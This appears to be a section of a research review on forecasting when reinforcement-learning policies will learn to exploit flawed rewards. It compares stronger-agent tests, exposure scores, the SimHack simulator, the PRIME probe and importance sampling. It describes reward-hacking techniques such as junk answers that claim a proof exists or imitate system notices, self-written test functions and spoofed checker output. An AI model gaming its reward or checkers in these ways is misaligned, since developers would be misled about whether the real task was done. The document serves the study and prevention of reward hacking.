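If somebody has confirmed the stronger agent's exploits, all 25 warnings correctly identify a reward that can be exploited, but only 12 (48%) correctly predict that the planned policy will exploit it. A designer who expected every reward to fail would be right 38% of the time, so a warning adds little here. Finding no exploit is more useful, because only 3 of the 15 rewards that the stronger agent did not exploit went on to fail. Requiring both agents to learn the same exploit is a stricter standard. If the planned policy learned a different exploit in four of the 12 correctly predicted cases, only eight would count.

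### What the 2022 experiments support

Pan and colleagues marked their thresholds only after training all the networks on each ladder. Their results are good evidence that exploits exist, but they can't show that anyone could have forecast the thresholds. The study also had no planned policy to make a forecast about.

Suppose a tester trains networks of six sizes on the traffic task and only the two largest park their cars. The largest network's behaviour is a correct forecast if the designers planned to use the second-largest size, and a false alarm if they planned to use any of the four smaller ones. Designers who test only the largest network can't know whether the one they planned to use would also park its cars.

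If all agents above a certain capability use an exploit and none below it do, a stronger agent will use the exploit whenever the planned agent does. But a stronger agent can miss an exploit if its extra capability leads it away from that exploit, or if equally capable agents behave differently. In Riverraid, for example, only some agents used the bug that halts the plane, so a tester who trained a single large agent might never have seen it.

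### Forecasting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues predicted which exploits would appear and when, recorded the predictions before training, and then checked them. They based these predictions on the planned policy's own tendencies, not on a stronger agent.

The researchers started with 14 kinds of junk answer, including empty symbols, repeated phrases and bare claims to be correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted a typical example of each kind on 471 mathematics problems. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell into any of the 14 kinds, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with junk. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that a kind that was rare in one was common in another.

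They then sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy at each level of difficulty. With 256 answers in a training step, the exposure of one kind of junk is

256 × p × a

where p is how often the starting policy writes it and a is how often the judge accepts it. The result is the number of accepted junk answers to expect per step at the start of training.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, 24 on hard problems and 12 on easy ones. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, all on hard problems. The table compares three ways of predicting which exploit the policy would learn first.

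| Rule for naming the first exploit | Correct in the 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 |
| Highest acceptance rate by the judge | 6 |
| Most frequent in the starting policy | 2 |

In five of these runs, the first exploit did not rank highest on either factor, so a tester who studied only the judge or only the policy would have predicted the wrong exploit.

The 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Exposure also has a smaller lead over the judge's acceptance rate in identifying whether a policy exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974 on this task, against 0.937 for the acceptance rate alone.

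Junk made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, far more than a developer would be likely to overlook. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two kinds of junk, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one kind was more common in the policy and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in all six runs, and exploitation always began inside the forecast window. The windows were wide, though. In one run the window ran from step 44 to step 153, with a central estimate of step 82, and exploitation began at step 60. Exploitation began earlier than the central estimate in all six runs.

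The idea has some independent support. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty verifiers and conclude that the harm depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs. They describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the loss of accuracy tracked a trigger's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. When the checker rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

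### Two starting policies, one judge

Two of the six additional runs show how the identity forecast can fail when one agent stands in for another. Both used the same judge and base model, but junk replaced 60 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples for policy A and 76 for policy B.

| Policy | Junk answer | Frequency in the policy | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure | First exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
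| A | Claims an expert analysis | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Claims a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Claims a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| B | Imitates a system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

A tester who had used policy B to forecast policy A would have been right that the judge has an exploitable flaw and roughly right about when the trouble would start, but wrong about the exploit. The two policies are the same size and had the same amount of training, so a stronger agent would probably differ from the planned policy in many more habits than A differs from B.

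A later exploit can replace the first one a policy learns. In another run with a policy prepared like A, the claim of expert analysis became established at step 50 and the claim of proof at step 70, but by step 300 only the claim of proof remained. Lyu and colleagues saw this kind of replacement in three of the four runs where the judge accepted the losing pattern more often than the winning one.

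GRPO's way of assigning credit explains this. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group, the average credit for an exploit with acceptance rate a is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of policy A's answers. A claim of expert analysis therefore earned about 0.98 and a claim of proof about 1.69, but the policy wrote the claim of proof only about a quarter as often. Once claims of expert analysis fill the groups, q approaches 0.61 and they earn nothing extra. A claim of proof still earns about 0.59, so it can take over if the policy still writes it. In the run in the table, policy A had stopped writing it and kept claiming expert analysis.

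A stronger agent trained for a long time may end up with a different exploit from the one the planned policy learns in a short run. The tester should record every exploit that appears during training, not only the one in the final checkpoint.

### When the warning is a false alarm

An exploit may be too difficult for the planned policy. In the programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the larger models hacked often and the smallest one rarely. A designer who planned to train the smallest model would have learned from a larger one that the tests had loopholes, but would have greatly overestimated how often the smallest model would use them.

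Rajan measured how much the number of tasks flagged as hackable depends on the attacker. The tasks were 49 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a change that behaved differently from the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Both attackers could see part of the reference fix, which a policy in training could not. Hiding it from Sonnet 5.5 lowered the figure to 32.0%.

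Rajan also compared the weaker attacker's flags with the results of one agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent solved 43% of the 14 flagged tasks and 29% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.53). This is a poor test of the forecast because three of the 14 flags were mistaken and an agent can solve a hackable task without hacking it.

A second comparison suggests that models seldom use many of the flaws they could find. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks when told to attack them. Rajan then reviewed 1,344 passing solutions that five leading models had submitted in ordinary use and judged 12 of them wrong. The review left out tasks that had already been fixed or excluded, so it doesn't show how often models used the exploits found in the attacks. Both counts are lower bounds.

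These attackers were told to cheat, whereas a stronger agent in a scaling experiment learns exploits because they increase its reward. Its exploits should therefore be more relevant to the planned policy than an attacker's, but no one seems to have compared the two.

Sometimes the planned policy exploits a flaw but does little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which leaky unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests differed by only 0.20. A tester who counts exploits without measuring the true reward would record this as a hit.

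### When the stronger agent misses the exploit

A stronger agent may be too good at the task to need the exploit, as some of the results on model size suggested. The credit formula shows how this can happen even when both agents know the exploit. Suppose a judge accepts a junk answer 61% of the time. If the planned policy's ordinary answers pass 21% of the time, the junk answer gets a credit of 0.98, so training reinforces it. If a hypothetical stronger agent's ordinary answers pass 70% of the time, the same junk answer gets a credit of −0.20, so training removes it.

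The easy problems in the exposure study had a similar effect. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers on easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% on hard ones. A tester who gives the stronger agent harder tasks to prevent this should make them hard enough that the agent passes about as often as the planned policy does on its own tasks.

The tester may also strengthen the agent in the wrong way. One Riverraid proxy passed the network-size test even though longer training exposed the same kind of flaw. Some exploits may need two improvements together, such as the larger network and better observations in the invented traffic example. Raising one capability at a time would miss these, so it makes sense to raise them all first and test them separately if a problem appears.

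In the exposure study, the outcome depended on the habits the agent started with, which the four capability axes don't cover. Lyu and colleagues used the most vulnerable judge and hard problems, and exploitation emerged within 300 steps in all three runs with junk in the fine-tuning data but in none of the three matching controls without it. A stronger agent fine-tuned on clean data could therefore miss a flaw that a weaker planned agent, fine-tuned on carelessly filtered data, would find quickly.

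### Repairing only what the test found

If the designers change the reward to block the exploits the stronger agent found, the planned policy may use another. Lyu and colleagues simulated such a repair in four runs by automatically rejecting one kind of junk. In all four, the policy found a different exploit or kept the one it had used before. In the two runs where they blocked the exploit that had previously come first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would win in three of the four runs.

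A task for software agents can have many exploits at once. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues describe such a task in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). It asks an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents found three ways to pass, and blocking any one leaves the other two. They installed empty packages with the right names, ran a dummy process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that prints the expected text.

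The same study compares a single repair with repeated rounds of attack and repair on 102 tasks. The researchers first moved the checking program out of the agent's reach, after which Claude Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 30.1% of attempts. A single repair, based on up to 15 successful attacks per task, lowered this to 24.5%. Repeated rounds, in which each attack targeted the latest version, lowered it to 12.1%. This suggests that a stronger-agent test should retrain the agent after each repair, which multiplies the amount of training.

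Developers of large models report that problems continue to appear after screening. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searched training environments for exploits until it could find none. The developers still audited the policy during training and cancelled the rewards of confirmed hacks, which stayed below 2% of attempts. *Avalon-M1* (2026), about a model trained to work in teams of agents, describes 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training, after audits before training. Some of the fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits. Neither document compares the exploits found in screening with those the policy found later, so neither shows how well screening forecast the later exploits.

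Finding no exploits after repairs also doesn't prove that none remain. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run a simulated online shop, distinguishes "no current model exploits this" from "no optimizer can profit from this". Its developers replay every known exploit after each change, which catches old exploits that return but not new ones.

### When no stronger agent exists

A company that trains the most capable model in the world has no larger, stronger model to test with, though it can train its own for longer or give it better access. The best substitute may be a weaker agent with an advantage that the planned agent won't have.

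Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, attack and repair the checkers with access to their source code. The repairs reduced Opus 5's rate of successful cheating from 69.9% of attempts to 12.1%. When Luna couldn't read the source code, the final rate was 25.8%, so access to the code made up for some of Luna's lack of capability. It didn't make up for all of it, since Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts against the repaired checkers when it could read their code too.

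For simple checkers, the tester may not need a capable model. Ray's *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, an automated search through unusual inputs, to small checkers for mathematics, tool use and code. The search reliably found wrong answers that earned a high reward, such as answers that pass because the checker accepts the first number it finds. This method can show with little effort that exploits exist, but the search doesn't share the planned policy's tendencies, so its results are weak evidence of which exploits that policy will find or when.

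### A favourable parallel

Research on emergent abilities gives some reason to think that artificially strengthened models can help forecast the abilities of ordinary ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked when language models would start to beat chance on a test that current models failed. They found that fine-tuning on examples of the task made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

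They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. If E is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, their formula is

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. They varied D and fitted the curve using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model. They then extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

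The predictions for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. On a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On the other two tests, it needed models that had used about half of that compute.

This resembles reward testing in that a boosted agent revealed something that ordinary agents did later, at larger scale. Snell and colleagues varied the size of the boost and extrapolated the trend back to no boost, rather than forecasting from one boosted model. A reward tester could do something similar by training agents at eight, four and two times the planned size, with ten runs each. If the exploit appears in nine, six and three runs respectively, it is probably rare at the planned size. If it appears in nine, nine and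 eight, the planned policy is at risk of finding it too. The extrapolation would fail if the ability to find the exploit appeared abruptly just above the planned size.

Snell and colleagues had correct answers to train on, but a tester looking for unknown exploits has no examples. Fine-tuning also shows what a model can do after being taught, whereas the planned policy has to discover the exploit and get more reward from it than from the intended task. If a stronger agent finds an exploit, it can supply the missing examples, and the tester can fine-tune a copy of the planned policy on a few of its transcripts. If the copy still can't learn the exploit, the stronger agent's exploit is probably a false alarm.

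### What the test costs

The compute for each training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. An agent with four times the parameters, trained for twice as many steps, therefore needs about 8 times the compute of the planned run. If the planned run costs $100,000, the test costs about $800,000, or more if the larger agent writes longer answers.

One test run may not be enough. If the stronger agent finds a certain exploit in 30% of runs, the tester needs seven runs for a better than 90% chance of seeing it, which takes 56 times the compute of the planned run. Repeating the test after each repair takes the same amount again. Doubling only the training length adds just the compute of one more planned run.

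The planned policy also takes less compute to train than any stronger agent. If a stronger agent needs eight times the compute, the designers could instead train eight more copies of the planned policy with different random seeds. If the policy finds an exploit in 20% of runs, they would have an 83% chance of seeing it at least once in those eight runs, and they would see it in the agent they plan to use. The stronger agent is worth the extra compute mainly for exploits that the planned policy would find very rarely, or only after a later upgrade.

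Measuring exposure takes even less compute. The 4,000 answers that Lyu and colleagues sampled from each starting policy amount to about 5% of the answers in one training run. But exposure can rank only exploits the tester already knows about, so the two methods work well together. A stronger agent can supply the list, and the planned policy's own answers can show which of those exploits are within its reach. A prompted attacker can also supply a list cheaply; Rajan's three runs of Sonnet 5.5 against 49 tasks cost $10.18 in fees.

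### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have recorded a stronger agent's exploits and then scored them against a planned policy trained on the same reward. Lyu and colleagues recorded their forecasts in advance, but based them on the planned policy. Deng and colleagues forecast onset from a few reference runs. Zeng and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from weaker attackers to stronger ones.

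*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it trains a "hacker" policy to exploit a fixed reward model, but it uses the hacker's answers to train a detector rather than to forecast what another policy will do. One of its results would complicate such a forecast. Training the hacker only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. A strong exploiter may therefore show some habits it learned from other rewards.

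The missing experiment could run as follows:

1. The researchers choose about 40 rewards, some with known flaws of varying difficulty, some with natural flaws and some that they believe to be sound.
2. They train several stronger agents on each reward, with different capability axes raised, and confirm every exploit against the true reward.
3. For each reward, they write down whether the planned policy will exploit it, which exploit it will learn first and at what step.
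4. They train the planned policy on the unchanged rewards, with several seeds each. People who haven't seen the forecasts look for exploits in its behaviour.
5. They count hits, false alarms and misses, check how often the forecast named the right exploit, and measure the error in the onset step.

The stronger agent's forecasts should be compared with forecasts that use no more compute, based on extra runs of the planned policy, its exposure to known exploits, and attacks by a prompted model. Even testing 40 reward functions would give only a rough answer. If the stronger agent's results predicted that the planned agent would exploit 30 of them, and 24 of those predictions proved correct, the true rate of correct predictions could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%.

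A second stage could repair each reward to remove the exploits on the stronger agent's list, then train the planned policy again. This would show how many of the planned policy's exploits the list had missed. Designers care most about this result because they usually repair known flaws.

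## Predicting onset from cheaper runs and early signs

Training a stronger agent can take several times as much compute as training the planned policy, and the result gives little indication of when the planned policy will start to exploit the reward. Some researchers have tried to forecast exploitation without training a stronger agent, by simulating the planned run, questioning the model while it trains, or estimating the probability of exploits that it still almost never produces.

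### Simulating the planned run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that forecasts onset before the planned run begins. Here onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Each forecast is for a particular recipe, which consists of a starting model, an ordered set of problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

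The main experiments use 992 programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will check the model's code, but the prompt doesn't show the function. The model can therefore write its own version, and code gets the reward if it passes either the real tests or the model's. An automatic detector labels every answer as correct, hacking or other.

SimHack ignores the neural network itself and tracks only the probability of each label on each problem:

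1. The researchers sample the starting model many times on every problem to estimate the three probabilities.
2. The simulator takes the next batch of problems in the recipe and draws labels at random for the answers. If the model hacks a problem 2% of the time and writes 16 answers, 72% of draws contain no hack.
3. It gives each answer credit in the way GRPO does, then updates the probabilities on every problem, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely on others.
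4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the recipe ends, and records when half of the answers hack.
5. It repeats the whole simulation 100 times, which gives a range of onset steps.

The update in step 3 works on log-odds. For each problem, the simulator starts from log(P(hacking)/P(other)) and adds an offset Δ for the effect of training. It does the same for correct answers. Leaving out some smoothing over time, each offset changes by

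Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

where η depends on the learning rate, and A and b depend on the labels and credits in the batch. A strengthens or weakens what training has already changed, and b adds something new. SimHack learns how A and b depend on the batch from a few real training runs, called reference runs.

Suppose the starting model hacks a problem in 0.1% of its answers, solves it in 10% and fails in the rest. An offset of 5 for hacking and 1 for correct answers raises the hacking share to 11% and the correct share to 21%. If the hacking offset then rises to 7, the hacking share rises to 48% and the correct share falls to 12%, even though the offset for correct answers is still 1.

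### How well SimHack predicted larger models

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3 0.6B, all with the same recipe. They then used it to forecast eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter version. The table compares these forecasts with predictions of five real runs from five other runs of the same recipe.

| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
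| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for misjudging early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

Five real runs can forecast onset less accurately than a simulator because their median depends heavily on chance, while SimHack takes its median over 100 simulated runs. The bottom row scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, and forecasts that are too late are penalised four times as heavily as those that are too early. A designer who wants to stop training before onset would care most about this row, where the two methods score almost the same.

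Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate than the others. Deng and colleagues don't explain this, but they record the last training step as the onset of any run that never reaches 50%, so hacking almost certainly never became dominant in the real or simulated runs. Predicting that correctly is useful, but it doesn't show how well either method predicts when hacking becomes dominant. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs, and SimHack has the smaller error on six of the remaining seven recipes.

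The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and a single run of the larger model took about 49. For one recipe, two real runs therefore use less compute than SimHack. One real run for each of eight recipes would take 392 GPU-hours, while SimHack can reuse the same ten reference runs for all eight.

The 133 hours exclude the first step, and the paper doesn't report how much compute that step took. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems produces about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as an average training run of the larger model. Sampling an answer takes less compute than training on one, but this step may still take more compute than the reference runs.

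SimHack is therefore most useful for choosing among many recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four ways of ordering the problems. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. But the reward was still flawed, and a longer run might have reached onset anyway.

Sampling more answers per problem was one of two common choices that led to earlier onset, because it gives a rare exploit more chances to appear. If the model hacks in 0.1% of its answers, a batch of 16 problems with 16 answers each has a 23% chance of containing a hack. With 64 answers each, the chance is 64%.

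The other change was putting easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation took hold only on hard problems. A tester could deliberately make both changes to provoke an exploit sooner without enlarging the network.

SimHack also estimates how strongly hacking on one problem spreads to others. In a second set of tasks, the prompt showed some example tests, and the model could pass by satisfying only those. At first, ordinary wrong code that happened to pass was fairly common and answers written to fit the examples were much rarer, but answers fitted to the examples came to dominate training. The three problems that SimHack ranked as spreading hacking most strongly all had shortcut answers. One such answer returned the right number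 for three specific inputs and zero for everything else.

### Asking the model about known exploits

Beigi and colleagues look for a warning sign in the planned run itself. Their PRIME (proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation) probe tests whether a model has learned how its proxy reward differs from the real task. They applied it to the 14-billion-parameter programming model that trained on incomplete tests with three loopholes.

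At each checkpoint, the researchers show the model the same programming tasks and finished solutions. They ask about three abilities:

- **Correctness self-assessment:** does the solution really solve the task?
- **Proxy recognition:** would a limited set of tests accept it, and what might they miss?
- **Exploit reasoning:** is there a specific way in which it could pass the tests despite failing the task?

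The model is given no test results. Two other language models score its replies from 0 to 5, and when these scores were grouped into high and low, human checkers agreed with more than 90% of them. Because the solutions never change, a change in the scores reflects a change in the model.

The abilities appeared in the order listed, all before sustained hacking began at step 164. Beigi and colleagues also looked for each ability in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads the question.

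| Ability | Appears in replies | Appears in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 103 | Step 96 |

The activation results come a few steps earlier, but a tester could not have obtained them in time, because the researchers worked out which activation patterns to look for from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had set in. A tester would have to take the patterns from one run and apply them to another.

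To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues use the replies to calculate the share of known exploits on which the model scores at least 4 for all three abilities. This share passed 0.15 more than 60 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25%, 0.35 about 40 steps before (near step 124), and 0.55 about 20 steps before. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report the same order of events at nearby values. A stricter test would fix the threshold on one run and use it to forecast another.

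The probe adds information beyond the current hack rate. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints by probe score and current hack rate, then recorded the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Later rate, low probe score | Later rate, medium score | Later rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model with a high score that rarely hacked went on to hack more than a model with a low score that already hacked often. However, checkpoints from the same run are similar, so they provide far fewer than 200 independent cases.

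A model can also have a high probe score without hacking, because it can understand an exploit and not use it. At about step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to the true reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while its probe score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. The probe score had correctly indicated that the model could still exploit the tests, but it couldn't be used to tell whether the model was doing so.

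There is less warning when a model has already learned to hack. In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Exploit reasoning about the remaining one then rose only 12 to 17 steps before the model began to use it heavily.

Reading the model's ordinary reasoning would have given less warning than asking it direct questions. About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked did not appear in its reasoning during training. At step 40 it defended 82% of the fixed example exploits as correct solutions, but by step 200 it defended only 14%. A model may therefore begin producing exploits before it understands them, which caused problems for a forecasting method that EleutherAI developed.

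### Estimating exploits that are still rare

EleutherAI tried to measure how often a model would exploit a checker at a stage when ordinary sampling finds almost no exploits. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the samples and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

Suppose a model begins its reasoning with a certain plan to cheat once in a million answers, and then exploits the checker half the time. Its exploit rate is one in two million. If a second model writes the same opening in 10% of its answers, a tester can borrow the opening and let the original model continue. One attempt in 20 will then produce an exploit. Each exploit counts for only one hundred-thousandth, because the original model is that much less likely to write the opening. The average comes out at one in two million again. In general,

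P(exploit) ≈ average of E × p(y)/q(y)

where y is the opening, p and q are its probabilities under the original and the second model, and E is 1 if the answer exploits the checker and 0 otherwise.

The second model has to write openings that lead to exploits but that the original model could plausibly write too. EleutherAI made one by fine-tuning a copy of the original on exploits without reasoning. When this "donor" reasoned first, it still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally revealed its intention to exploit. The researchers pasted the first few words of that reasoning into the original model's answer and let the original model continue.

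They tested the method on GPT-OSS 20B as it learned to exploit checkers. The table compares the estimates with the rates from ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first three estimates were between 60 and 100,000 times too low. The estimate also fell between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the real rate rose. By checkpoint 76 the estimates had the right order of magnitude, but some exceeded 100%. By then, ordinary sampling was enough to measure the rate.

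The estimates failed because the donor planned its exploits from the start, while the original model mostly didn't. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the original model's 56 exploits looked accidental, with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. At checkpoint 44 the figure was 16.7%. The donor's openings therefore missed the most common route to an exploit. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the sampling produces plenty of rare events.

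Importance sampling can work well when the openings cover the likely routes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a study of harmful answers, estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with ordinary estimates from 10,000 on most prompts. But a tester can confirm such agreement only for events common enough to appear in ordinary sampling. A low estimate for an exploit that doesn't appear there could mean that the exploit is rare or that the method missed it, so it can't show that a training run is safe.

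The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the earliest checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed 10% of answers. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.90, which rose to 1.00 with slightly more data. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the openings, the AUROCs were 0.27 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. The exploit became common in six of the 16 cases. Eight of the other ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mainly measured whether the method could distinguish one kind of training from another. The remaining two came from the model that had trained on exploits. Ranking those two below the six positive cases would happen by chance one time in 28, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

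The model also learned its exploits from examples rather than by trial and error. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning partly because it was cheaper and more predictable. Nobody has yet shown that the trend predicts which exploits a model will learn by trial and error.

### Other signs during training

Wang and colleagues added bonuses to a judge's scores for answers with features such as self-praise, and found an early sign in the first 60 training steps. They divided the odds that a good answer contains the feature by the odds that a bad answer does. If 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones contain self-praise, this odds ratio is (0.1/0.9)/(0.2/0.8), or 0.44.

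In both tasks, features with higher ratios took hold sooner. On medical questions, the ratio was 1.02 for blessing phrases, 0.91 for specific words and 0.57 for self-praise. On instruction following, it was 1.09 for specific words, 0.86 for a fixed format and 0.53 for self-praise. Chance alone would produce the matching order in both tasks only one time in 36. But Wang and colleagues report no ratios for the two features that never took hold, so the ratio may not predict whether an exploit will appear at all.

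Some signs appear too late to predict onset. Prime Intellect measured how much the hidden bonus varied between answers to the same prompt. The variation peaked within two steps of the hidden word reaching half of the answers. It peaks there because a yes-or-no bonus earned by a share p of answers has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

Other methods can find exploits that nobody has listed, but only once the model has begun to use them. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compute how training on each answer would change the model, and sort the answers into two groups by the result. Someone who doesn't know the loophole then reads 16 answers from each group and decides which group is hacking. On mathematics problems with a leaked answer, this worked from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became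 dominant at about step 20.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, change an answer's format while keeping its content and check whether the judge's score drops. They report that in runs with ten checkpoints, their combined detector raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. The tester has to guess which superficial features the judge might reward, but doesn't need an example of the exploit.

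Wang and colleagues also gave a language-model agent the training logs from six of their runs, without telling it which feature earned the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones and placed the onset within 20 steps of the reference on average. This can help designers decide which checkpoint to return to, but the comparison requires answers from after the onset.

### Comparing the forecasts with a stronger agent

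The compute estimates below are rough because the studies used models of different sizes. The estimate for the stronger agent is based on four times the planned parameters and twice the planned steps.

| Method | Compute | What the tester needs beforehand | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | About 8 planned runs | A way to recognise exploits when they appear | Whether the reward has exploits, and possibly which one the planned policy will learn |
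| SimHack | About 2.7 planned runs, reusable across recipes, plus the initial sampling | A detector for the exploit, and small models that learn it | A range of onset steps for each recipe |
| PRIME probe | The planned run up to the warning, plus questions at each checkpoint | Examples of the exploit | Roughly how many steps remain before onset |
| Importance sampling | Fine-tuning a copy of the model, plus sampling at early checkpoints | Examples of the exploit | Which kinds of exploit will become common |
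| Exposure | About 5% of the answers in a planned run, plus an audit of the judge | A list of possible exploits | Which exploit comes first, and a window for its onset |

The methods that need less compute give more precise forecasts than training a stronger agent does, particularly about timing. They also apply directly to the policy the designers intend to train. However, the PRIME probe and importance sampling start only once that policy is training, so they can save the rest of a run but can't help a designer decide whether to begin it.

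All four alternatives in the table depend on knowing the exploit. SimHack's tests covered two loopholes, each with its own detector. If a model found a different way to pass while failing the full tests, the detector would probably label the answer "other", and the simulator would forecast no hacking. Beigi and colleagues used three known loopholes and chose their example exploits by comparing the proxy reward with the true one.

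EleutherAI's experiment is not an exception, even though the original model never trained on the kinds of exploit used in the test. The donor did, and every problem included a hint that explained its exploit. EleutherAI also points out that a model could find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

A stronger agent doesn't need a list of exploits, because training rewards it for any it can find, though somebody still has to notice that its behaviour fails the intended goal. The designers could then use its transcripts to write a detector for SimHack, supply examples for the PRIME probe or train a donor. None of these studies tested that combination, and it could fail if the small reference models can't learn what the stronger agent found. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, for example, the smallest model rarely hacked, so SimHack could have learned little from its runs.
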